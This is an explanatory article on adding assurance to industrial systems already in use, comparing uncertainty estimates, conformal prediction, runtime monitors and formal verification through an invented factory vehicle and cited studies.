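# Adding assurance to industrial systems step by step: uncertainty estimates, runtime monitors and formal verification of critical parts

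## Adding assurance to a system already in use

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties the claim to a system "operating within its defined scope", so a machine can have sound assurance in one factory and none in another. Engineers often present the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, divide a safety case into evidence and argument. The evidence includes safety analyses, software inspections and functional tests. The argument explains which claim each item supports and how those claims together show that the system is acceptably safe.

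Organisations that want more assurance for a system they already run can use uncertainty estimates, runtime monitors or formal verification. An uncertainty estimate is a number or set attached to a model's output that indicates how likely the output is to be wrong, or which answers remain possible. A runtime monitor is software that checks a running system's inputs, internal state or outputs against a rule or statistic and reports violations. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies a specification under stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement of what a component must and must not do. Engineers can add estimates and monitors to a running system with little change to it. Formal verification gives stronger guarantees but usually requires redesign and specialists. Engineers disagree about where to begin.

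### Why the product usually comes first

In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove software correct. They advise managers to bring in proof from the earliest stages of development, which is no longer possible for a company whose product is already in use.

Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, studied a maker of industrial control systems. Its product had evolved since the 1980s to over a million lines of code and was certified at Safety Integrity Level 2. An integrity level is the grade of rigour that a safety standard requires for a component, and it rises with the harm that the component's failure could cause. Before committing a change, developers there fill in a twelve-question report, including which files the change touches, at what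 integrity levels, which documents need editing and which tests need rerunning. The reports become part of the safety case that an external assessor reads. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires this kind of analysis to cover the affected modules and the earlier safety activities that the team must repeat. The engineers estimated that they each spend 50 to 100 hours a year on this work. That estimate comes from 14 interviews, and the self-reported time for an average analysis ranged from five minutes to two days.

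A new safety feature goes through the same process as any other change. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, report that many people see traditional assurance as costly and as a brake on innovation, and an approved safety case gives a team one more reason to leave working code alone. But a change need not reopen the whole case. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that keeps a component's interface contract may need only local re-assurance, while a changed boundary between components can invalidate several claims downstream. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that marks each element of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse after a change. The algorithm needs a map that links the system model to the safety case, and many firms lack a good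 one. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research in which companies managed the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no traceability records. Without the map, a team cannot tell in advance how much of its case a redesign would affect, so a small addition at the edge of the system looks attractive.

Old code is hard to prove correct for other reasons too. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, tried to add formal tools to a safety-critical C++ system at the defence company BAE Systems. The system had few design models, so tools that check models were of little use. Its requirements documents described the whole system, while requirements for individual functions were in an issue tracker. None of these requirements translated directly into the input and output conditions that a proof tool checks, so the team had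 to work those out by hand. The engineers were reluctant to learn annotation languages, with some reason, since one tool needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop. They were more receptive to static analysers, which inspect code without running it and need no annotation, but together these tools produced over 160,000 detections, a quarter of them in library code.

Few people have the skills to write formal proofs. In 19 of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed, participants mentioned the expertise that proof requires, and in 12 they raised the problem of keeping proofs valid as the code changes.

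Customers and release schedules further limit what can be changed. The control-systems company in the study by Borg and colleagues sells some features before it builds them, and after its "code complete" milestone it treats every change as a bug correction, so the schedule has no place for a redesign. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recounts the experience of an engineer whose software measures wafers in a semiconductor plant. When he changed some data that his component collected for its own use, other teams complained because they had quietly come to rely on it. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble where those teams had already compensated for it.

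### An invented example: the factory vehicle

The vehicle in this example carries parts between workstations in a factory where people also walk. The vehicle and all its numbers are invented. A person detector, trained by machine learning, processes camera images and issues a stop command when someone is too close. A route planner picks the aisles. A braking controller turns stop commands into braking force. A fleet server assigns jobs over the factory network and sets the speed limit. The vehicle has run for three years, the factory depends on it, and the manufacturer can afford one specialist in formal verification for one year.

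The critical subsystems deserve the effort. These are the parts whose failure could by itself cause serious harm, or which must work for a safety or security property to hold. Engineers find them by hazard analysis, which IEC 61508 and the machinery standard ISO 12100 require before commissioning, as *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) notes. The analysis starts with possible harms and works back to the components that could cause them. In *Physical AI* (2026), a hazard record lists who or what could be harmed, the triggering conditions, the observable signals and the severity. For the vehicle, one record would list a worker on foot as the person at risk; the worker stepping out between racks while the vehicle travels at full speed as the trigger; a person inside the stopping distance and no braking as the signals; and serious injury as the severity.

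One common method for the next step is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it, analysts define the system's boundary to include its operators, look for control actions that would be unsafe, trace each to its possible causes, and turn those causes into design constraints. The method grew out of the observation that accidents can result from interactions between parts that all work correctly.

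Here the unsafe action is to keep driving when a person is within stopping distance. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, analyse a warehouse vehicle much like this one and derive its minimum separation from the worst case, in which vehicle and person approach each other at top speed. Suppose the invented vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, needs half a second to detect a person and issue the command, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 1 metre before the brakes act and 1 metre while braking, which takes 1.5 seconds in total. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.4 metres in that time. The detector must therefore detect people while they are still at least 4.4 metres away.

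Suppose someone now raises the speed limit on the fleet server to 3 metres per second. The same arithmetic gives 6.95 metres, so the range of a detector that was adequate before is now too short, even though no component has failed and no code has changed. Changes like this are easy to approve without much scrutiny because they look like mere data. Shaw recalls the faulty configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024, which brought down 8.5 million Windows machines even though the company had validated its code months earlier.

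| Part | Failure that matters | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Misses a person within 4.4 metres, or reports too late | Yes |
| Braking controller | Does not stop the vehicle within 1 metre of a command | Yes |
| Route planner | Chooses a slow or crowded aisle | No, while all aisles are level |
| Fleet server | Assigns a job late | No |
| Fleet server's speed setting | Raises the speed above 2 metres per second | Yes |

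The fleet server appears twice because criticality is a property of functions, and one computer can host several. If the braking controller enforces its own speed cap, a small design change, the large, networked server is no longer critical. The route planner's entry is also conditional. Braking takes longer down a ramp, so a planner that begins to use the ramp invalidates the calculation even when it works as designed. Any such table is provisional because, as *Physical AI* cautions, STPA cannot guarantee that its model of the system is complete.

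### Logical and statistical guarantees

The braking controller and the detector are both critical, but they allow different kinds of evidence. An engineer can specify that the controller must bring the vehicle to rest within 1 metre of a stop command, from any speed up to 2 metres per second on a dry, level floor. Formal verification can then cover every speed and every sequence of commands that the specification allows. According to *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024), tests sample individual runs and give probabilistic answers, while an exhaustive formal method gives a yes or no answer about all possible behaviours, relative to the specification.

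If the factory washes its floors every evening, a vehicle whose controller has a correct proof for dry floors can still hit someone. The proof also depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, whether or not anyone has verified it. For the vehicle, this includes the speed sensor, the processor, the compiler that translated the program, and the brake pads.

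Nobody can write a matching specification for the detector, because the arrays of pixels that contain a person can't be defined in logic. Its developers showed it labelled examples instead. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, which had contributors from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) single out this reliance on data as the difference between learned components and classical ones, whose behaviour is determined by instructions. Without a specification to verify the detector against, engineers are left with counting its errors.

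If the detector misses people with probability *p*, the chance of no miss in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the bound that Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites for such tests at 95% confidence. So 3,000 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below one in a thousand. If the vehicle meets 200 people a day, that bound still permits a miss every five days. A bound of one in a million requires three million trials without a miss. The trials must be independent, so 3,000 video frames of the same worker don't qualify, and the results apply only to the detector version tested.

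The bound also assumes that future encounters will resemble the sample. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers used to build and test it. Dark winter jackets or a new lighting system could cause such a shift. Rueß and Burton (2022) observe in *Safe AI* that a system's operating domain can drift over time into conditions that its designers neglected.

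Tan concludes that logical and statistical guarantees differ in kind rather than degree, which seems right because no number of failure-free trials amounts to a proof. But one analysis can combine them. Proma and colleagues describe their warehouse with four yes-or-no factors (a doorway, an obstacle, a person, another vehicle). They take the probabilities of moving between the resulting situations from tests, then use a model checker to compute the chance of failure exhaustively. In their grid, the chance of passing straight to failure is 1% from an empty aisle and 7% when a person is present. Although the computation is exact, it relies on estimated probabilities, and the model omits situations that never came up in testing.

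### Evidence before release and evidence from operation

Proofs and tests produce evidence before release, when a bad result only causes delay. Rueß and Burton note that current certification regimes expect correct and complete specifications at that point, which are hard to provide for learned components. A system in use produces a different kind of evidence, so Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, separate the verification of a learned model from its monitoring and updating after deployment.

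Only evidence from operation can show that an assumption no longer holds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes frameworks in which monitors check for deviations from design-time assumptions. On the vehicle, a monitor could log the floor's slope, the actual speed and the brightness of the images, each of which underlies a claim in the safety case. SMIRK, an automotive system discussed in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), pairs its safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike the training data, and experts review what the monitor finds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) treats confidence in the argument as a quantity to revise during operation.

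Such a loop matters most where the product keeps changing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that retraining, data refreshes and model updates can each invalidate earlier evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds less obvious triggers, among them sensor recalibration, firmware updates and new users, though it asks for an impact analysis of each relevant change, not complete recertification every time. The drawback of operational evidence is that it becomes available only when people are already walking in front of the vehicle.

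### Four positions on where to begin

With one specialist and one year, the manufacturer could follow any of these:

- Start with uncertainty estimates (conformal prediction is one way to compute them) and monitors, because they leave the running system almost untouched and begin to yield evidence at once.
- Start with proof of the most critical part, on the precedent of projects such as the verified operating-system kernel seL4, because some failures are too serious to leave to sampling.
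- Prove only the switch and the fallback: leave the complicated components unproved, and verify the small mechanism that takes control from them and brings the vehicle to a safe stop.
- Use light methods such as testing, static analysis and monitoring across the whole system, and reserve proof for a few boundaries where a violated assumption would do most damage.

Many of these methods can be combined. Brugger and colleagues recommend proof for critical components and lighter methods elsewhere, and suggest monitors to detect when unverified code violates an assumption of the proof. In the switch-and-fallback design, a monitor or an uncertainty estimate can trigger the switch. Tan credits a 2025 paper by Bloomfield and Rushby with the underlying idea that a strongly assured guard can compensate for a component that permits only weak assurance.

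However, combining the parts changes how critical they are. A monitor that only writes to a log can fail without hurting anyone. Once it can trigger the brakes and the safety case relies on it to do so, it is no longer a small addition and belongs in the table of critical parts at the corresponding integrity level.

Following one position leaves less of the specialist's year for the others. The choice is hard for the hypothetical vehicle because its detector is at least as critical as its brakes and much more likely to fail, but only the brakes have a specification that they can be formally proved to meet.

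## Starting with uncertainty estimates

The main argument for starting with uncertainty estimates is that the manufacturer of the factory vehicle can add one to the person detector without changing the network inside. The detector is the part most likely to fail, and operators learn from the estimate which of its outputs to distrust.

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) describes how a plant might use an uncertainty estimate. A model inspects the surfaces of mass-produced parts and passes doubtful ones to a human inspector. The plant wants to automate as much of the inspection as possible, provided that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave with a defect. An overall error rate doesn't show which parts need rechecking. Suppose the model misclassifies 2% of parts. If the errors could be among any of the parts, inspectors must recheck everything,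 but if nearly all of them are among the tenth of parts with the lowest confidence, inspectors can recheck only that tenth.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A detector can be unreliable on an image for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, as when a worker in poor light is half hidden behind a rack. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more images of the same kind doesn't remove it, although a better camera might. Or the image may show something unlike anything in the training data, such as a worker crouching under a tarpaulin. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on more images of such cases would reduce it.

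Sicking and colleagues note that most methods that read uncertainty directly from a network's output capture noise in the data. A detector can therefore assign high confidence to a scene unlike anything in its training set, so epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, is worth estimating too. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) found that, on synthetic data, a model could reduce the risk of its decisions by declining to classify a fairly small fraction of cases.

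### Calibration and ensembles

An estimate is calibrated if about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are right. Engineers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group outputs by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a detector is right on 80 of 100 images at 90% confidence and on 60 of 100 at 60% confidence, the error is 5 percentage points.

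Temperature scaling is the easiest way to correct a network's confidence estimates. A network computes raw scores and converts them to probabilities. Before this conversion, the engineer divides the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities best fit labelled images from outside the training set. In a yes-or-no detector, a raw score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%, and a temperature of 2 reduces that to 88%.

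Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence in a detector that reports the chance that an image contains a person. It doesn't change how the detector ranks images, so it can't help separate right outputs from wrong ones. If 2% of images contain a person, a detector that reported a 2% chance for every image would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which images contain one.

An ensemble of, say, five networks trained from different random starting points can add information that one network lacks. The engineer averages their probabilities and treats disagreement among them as a sign of too little training data. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) classes ensembles with the methods that extend the model, which makes them harder to add to a finished product. The manufacturer would need the original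 training data, and the vehicle would have to run all five networks within its half-second reaction time. The networks can also make the same mistake because they are trained on the same images.

### Split conformal prediction on the vehicle's detector

Split conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the detector gives each image two probabilities that add up to 100%, one for "person within 4.4 metres" and one for "clear". The manufacturer then proceeds as follows:

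1. Collect 999 labelled images from outside the training set.
2. Give each image a score, which is one minus the probability that the detector assigned to the right answer. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. Sort the scores and find the threshold. For *n* images and an error target α, it is the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and a 5% target, this is the 950th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
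4. In operation, keep every answer whose score is at most 0.80, which means every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

An image with a 93% probability of a person gives the set {person}, and one with a 96% probability of a clear aisle gives {clear}. When the probabilities are 35% and 65%, the set contains both answers, and the vehicle has to treat the image as undecided.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 95%. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which uses the same formula to predict the movement of obstacles around a robot, explains why. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the first 950 with a probability of 95%. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the detector, although a poor detector produces more undecided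 sets.

The argument needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally probable. Successive video frames of one worker violate it. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect of such grouping on a related method, using AI agents that had made eight attempts at each task. The chosen threshold should have exceeded its error budget at most 5% of the time but did so in 17.5% of resamples. A change in conditions can have a larger effect. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so less than 30% of the time on a second group of patients.

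Even where the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over images. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 images show an empty aisle and 100 show a person. If the prediction sets are right for all the empty aisles but only half the people, they are right 950 times out of 1,000, which still meets the guarantee. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration images, the coverage of any one threshold will usually be between about 93.5% and 96.5%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people overlook both points when they describe the guarantee as applying to a specific prediction set.

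The manufacturer can fix the problem with the empty aisles by calibrating each answer separately, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does. If all 999 images contain a person, the 5% target applies to people. But if each of the vehicle's 200 daily encounters counts as one image, that target still permits ten misses a day, which may be suitable for sorting cases but is far too weak for protecting people. For a target of one in a thousand, the threshold is the 999th score, which is the largest, so 999 is the minimum number of images. A stricter target would need more.

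Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), including researchers from SNCF and Thales, tried the method on a problem close to industrial use in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*. They used an existing detector to draw a box around each signal in 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines. The box rarely covered the whole signal, so they used conformal prediction to compute a margin for each side. Because an error on any side leaves part of the signal outside the box, they allowed each side a quarter of the 10% error target. The share of detected signals that lay entirely inside their box rose from 10.6% to 92.1%. A second version, with margins proportional to the size of the box, reached 89.4% and more than doubled the average box area.

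These percentages leave out signals that the detector missed, because only boxes it has drawn can be enlarged. The vehicle would have the same problem if its detector drew boxes around people. The calculation with 999 images avoids this only because each image is classified as a whole, so a missed person counts as an error.

### The uncertainty wrapper

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) developed a different add-on, the uncertainty wrapper, which can use information that the model never receives. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. Engineers list conditions that affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these conditions, sorts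 situations into groups with similar error rates. The engineers then count the model's errors in each group on fresh labelled data and compute an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports its bound. A separate scope model estimates the chance that the system is operating outside its intended setting, for example from its GPS position.

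For the vehicle, a dim aisle therefore gets its own uncertainty estimate instead of being averaged with bright ones. Safety engineers can also read the tree and object to it. But each group needs enough data. The decision trees in the study kept at least 200 examples per group and used 99.9% confidence. Even if the model makes no mistakes on 200 independent examples, the upper bound on its error rate at that confidence is about 3.4%.

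Groß and colleagues tested a wrapper on German traffic signs, using series of ten images taken as a car approaches. The model misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The wrapper could then guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, an error probability of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The result is impressive given the model's error rate, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers added rain, haze and dirt to the images artificially, and built no scope model. The calibration data also repeated the same 392 series 28 times each in different simulated weather, so the examples were not independent and the 99.9% confidence level is probably too optimistic.

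The study also found that multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, as if the errors were independent, made the result badly overconfident, because darkness or dirt affects all the images in a series. For the same reason, ten outputs of "clear" in a dim aisle are much weaker evidence than ten independent checks.

Wrappers take little compute to run, but someone has to work out which conditions matter. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for four networks that identify cell types in blood samples from 100 donors. The useful factors differed between cell types, and for two types the additional factors brought no improvement. The researchers consider conformal prediction better when a range of answers is useful, but used wrappers because each network gives a single yes-or-no answer.

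### Language models

Estimating uncertainty is harder for a language model, because it can word one answer in many ways and the probability of a particular wording is a poor indicator of whether the content is right. A common approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model generates its answers, and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls in group *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

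Suppose a technician's AI assistant gives ten answers to a question about a bolt's tightening torque. If all ten answers give 40 newton metres, however they are worded, the entropy is 0. If five give 40 and five give 60, it is 0.69, and if all ten values differ, it is 2.3. The method works with any model that returns text, but the model must answer each question several times. The method doesn't detect the error when the model gives the same wrong torque ten times, because the entropy is then 0.

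*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares methods of estimating confidence that need at most one extra pass through a model. It leaves out repeated sampling because of the computation it requires. The tests used a small open model with two billion parameters and questions with known answers. The paper measures how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

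Asking the model to state its own confidence performed close to guessing. It produced only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, which leaves few places to put a threshold. Yet its calibration error was 0.07, among the lowest in the comparison, because its values stayed near the model's overall accuracy. The average probability of the words in the answer scored 0.80. The best result, about 0.88, came from the paper's own method, a simple formula trained on the model's internal state to predict whether an answer is right. Of the answers this formula rated above 0.5, 95% were correct, and they included 76% of all the correct answers. The formula's calibration error was 0.22, three times that of the self-ratings, so choosing an estimate by calibration error alone would have led an organisation to one of the worst for deciding which answers to accept.

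The ranking may not carry over to other questions. More than 98% of the test answers came from a dataset in which the model finds the answer in a given passage. On the 164 questions the model had to answer from its own knowledge, the trained formula scored 0.62, no better than asking the model to judge the answer in a separate call.

What an organisation can use depends partly on how much access its supplier gives it:

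| Method | Access needed | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Raw scores | One division per score |
| Ensemble of five | Training data, to train five networks | Five networks instead of one |
| Split conformal prediction | Outputs with a score | One comparison per possible answer |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Outputs, and readings of conditions such as brightness | A short series of yes-or-no checks |
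| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Outputs | Ten answers, then a comparison of their meanings |
| Formula trained on the internal state | Internal state | One small calculation |

All of these methods except the ensemble and semantic entropy also need labelled examples from outside the training set. Semantic entropy needs some too if a threshold has to meet an error target.

### From an estimate to a decision

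To act on an uncertainty estimate, an organisation sets a confidence threshold. The system handles the cases above it and declines to answer the rest, which is called abstention. Those cases go to a person or a fallback, which is a simpler, trusted behaviour such as a controlled stop. The two measures of the result are the share of cases the system handles and its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold reduces the share and usually the error rate.

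*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) shows how much manual review a cautious confidence threshold can require. Its classifier for surface defects made two mistakes on 270 images. The developers set the threshold at 90%, a value they had chosen by trial during development. This sent 237 images (87.78%) to inspectors, including the two misclassified ones. The system classified the other 33 correctly, but that result alone is compatible with an error rate of up to 9%. Both mistakes appear to be among the 14 images with confidence below 60%, so a threshold of 60% would have caught them with 14 inspections instead of 237.

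Adopting 60% for that reason would be a mistake, since anyone can find a perfect threshold after seeing the errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure of choosing the threshold on one set of data, testing it on another, and not relaxing it after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the requirements, the system doesn't qualify to work unattended.

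*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. In its case study, one AI model answers questions about financial reports and a second model scores each answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. Experts check a sample of the answers that passed, and a statistical test shows which combinations of score threshold and number of attempts keep the error rate below 5%. For a single combination fixed in advance, 59 checks without an error would be enough at 95% confidence. Testing many combinations requires more checks, because it raises the chance that one passes by luck. The method uses the approved combination that releases the most answers, or sends every answer to experts if no combination passes the test.

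As the number of expert checks grew, the share of questions answered without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% on average, with errors at around 1.2%. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. The gain is limited because experts still had to review about three quarters of the questions.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used such a confidence threshold in production since its survey for 2014. Employers describe workplace injuries in their own words, and the Bureau assigns each description standard codes for details such as the occupation, type of injury and part of the body. A model assigns a code if its confidence exceeds the threshold, and otherwise a person does. To choose the threshold, Bureau staff tried several values, compared the resulting mix of machine and human codes with a trusted reference set, and looked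 for the value that gave the best overall quality. This method accounts for human coding errors as well as the model's.

The model assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and none of the others. It assigned about 85% of all codes by 2019 and about 92% for 2021 and 2022. The automated share fell in 2020 because the Bureau gave every case that mentioned Covid to human coders, as the model had not been trained on such cases. It fell again in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). The share for type of injury, for example, dropped from 95% to 72%, while the share for occupation rose. The Bureau gives no cause, but it had planned to introduce a new version of the classification that year, covering every field except occupation. These percentages don't measure accuracy, and the Bureau acknowledged in an earlier paper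 that automatic coding still made "plenty of errors".

An injury report can wait for a human coder, but the vehicle needs an automatic fallback because there is no time for someone to study an image. It could slow to 1 metre per second whenever the conformal set contains both answers. By the same calculation as before, this shortens the distance at which it must detect a person from 4.4 to 2.35 metres. However, slowing down loses time. If the camera takes ten images per second and 3% are undecided, the vehicle will get an undecided image about every three seconds on average, although these images will tend to come in runs.

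*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) presents a more refined version for a robot that shares its workspace with a person. A network uses camera images to predict where the person's joints will be next, and conformal prediction puts a sphere around each predicted position. Before each move, the robot plans a complete stop to follow it. It makes the move only if its path up to the end of that stop avoids all the space the person could occupy. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed this check, which also ends in a stop. The conformal regions had 7.6 times less volume than those from a standard model that assumes people can move at 2 metres per second in any direction, so the robot should need to stop less often.

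The team calculated that the probability of a dangerous failure is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999% confidence. The safety grade that such robots commonly need has a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the researchers describe their result as necessary but not sufficient for that grade. The calculation assumes that people behave as in the test data and that someone is in the robot's workspace for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would put the bound over the limit.

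## Starting with runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can be even easier to add than an uncertainty estimate. It can run on a small separate computer that receives copies of the factory vehicle's signals and sends nothing back, so the vehicle drives as before if the monitor crashes. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that easy integration was among the most frequently reported benefits. Some of the monitors required no change to the existing code.

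Monitors can also follow a model over time, which matters because consecutive errors are more dangerous than isolated ones. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue that a single wrong output doesn't cause an accident in a well-designed industrial system, but a model that keeps failing leaves the system exposed to any second fault. The vehicle's camera takes ten images per second. If vehicle and worker approach each other at a combined 3.6 metres per second, the gap between them closes by 36 centimetres for each missed image, and a full second of missed images uses up 3.6 of the 4.4 metres available.

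### What a monitor can check

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) classifies monitors that work independently of a model by whether they analyse the model's inputs, internal state or outputs.

Kaakai and Raffi built a runtime monitor for a model that classifies photographs of rear-axle welds at a Renault plant. The monitor raises an alarm if an image is too dark, too bright or too blurred. The team set the limits by degrading test images until the model's performance dropped sharply. The French testing body LNE then tried the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of degradation, it raised an alarm for 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, and 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. LNE checked only whether each image was degraded, not whether the model had misjudged the weld, so the test doesn't show how many bad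 welds the monitor would stop.

Ferreira and colleagues stress that unusual data isn't always dangerous and that familiar data can be, which matters for any monitor that looks for unusual inputs. A bright tarpaulin over an empty rack may look like nothing in the detector's training set but be harmless. The detector could also miss a worker in grey overalls in front of a grey rack, on an ordinary day with good light.

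An internal-state monitor checks a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process an image. Engineers can record the range of each activation on the training images, and the monitor then raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside those ranges. This can detect an unfamiliar scene even when the image's brightness and sharpness are normal. But the manufacturer needs access to the network's activations and has to record the ranges again after every retraining.

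Output checks need no such access. The vehicle's detector outputs only "person" or "clear", so there is little to check in a single output but more in a sequence. If three successive images give "person", "clear", "person", at least one output is probably wrong, because a worker can hardly leave the area and return within a fifth of a second. This check doesn't help when the detector misses a worker in every image, because the output is then the same as for an empty aisle.

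Kaakai and Raffi propose combining checks on the present with checks on the recent past, which can detect oscillations, and checks on the near future, which extrapolate a trend. Their published results cover only the checks on the present.

### A timed rule for the vehicle

Rules are easiest to write for signals with a physical meaning. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can express this requirement as a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The invented vehicle can have a similar rule. Its brakes should bring it to rest from 2 metres per second in 1 second, so its speed must reach zero within 1 second whenever the detector issues a stop command.

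Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events:

□ (stop → ◇≤1s speed = 0)

The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some moment within the next second". The monitor starts a timer at the stop command and reads the speed every quarter of a second. The table shows one stop on a dry floor and one on a wet floor, where the vehicle slows by only 1.6 metres per second every second.

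| Seconds after the command | Speed on dry floor (m/s) | Verdict | Speed on wet floor (m/s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Open | 2.0 | Open |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | Open | 1.6 | Open |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Open | 1.2 | Open |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | Open | 0.8 | Open |
| 1.0 | 0 | Satisfied | 0.4 | Violated |

On the wet floor, the vehicle comes to rest a quarter of a second too late, after 1.25 metres instead of 1. By the same calculation as for the dry floor, the detector would have to detect people at 5.05 metres instead of 4.4. The alarm comes too late to help with this stop, but it shows in time for the next one that the floor can no longer be assumed to be dry.

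Checking the trend could raise the alarm earlier. After the first quarter of a second, the speed has fallen by 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.5, and at that rate the stop will take 1.25 seconds. But with this check, one inaccurate speed reading is enough to cause a false alarm.

### NASA's runway-centreline tracker

Unlike the stopping time, many thresholds don't follow from simple physics. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) uses simulation to derive thresholds for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images, and a simple controller steers accordingly.

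A monitor called R2U2 checks timed rules on board. One rule allows the aircraft to be near the right-hand edge and pointing further right for at most 10 seconds, because after that it might leave the runway. Other rules forbid the network's output to jump around or stay frozen. R2U2 reads the signals once per second, which suits a slowly taxiing aircraft but would give only two readings during the vehicle's one-second stop. It tolerates short, infrequent violations to avoid too many false alarms. He and Schumann report that R2U2 needs very little computing power compared with the network.

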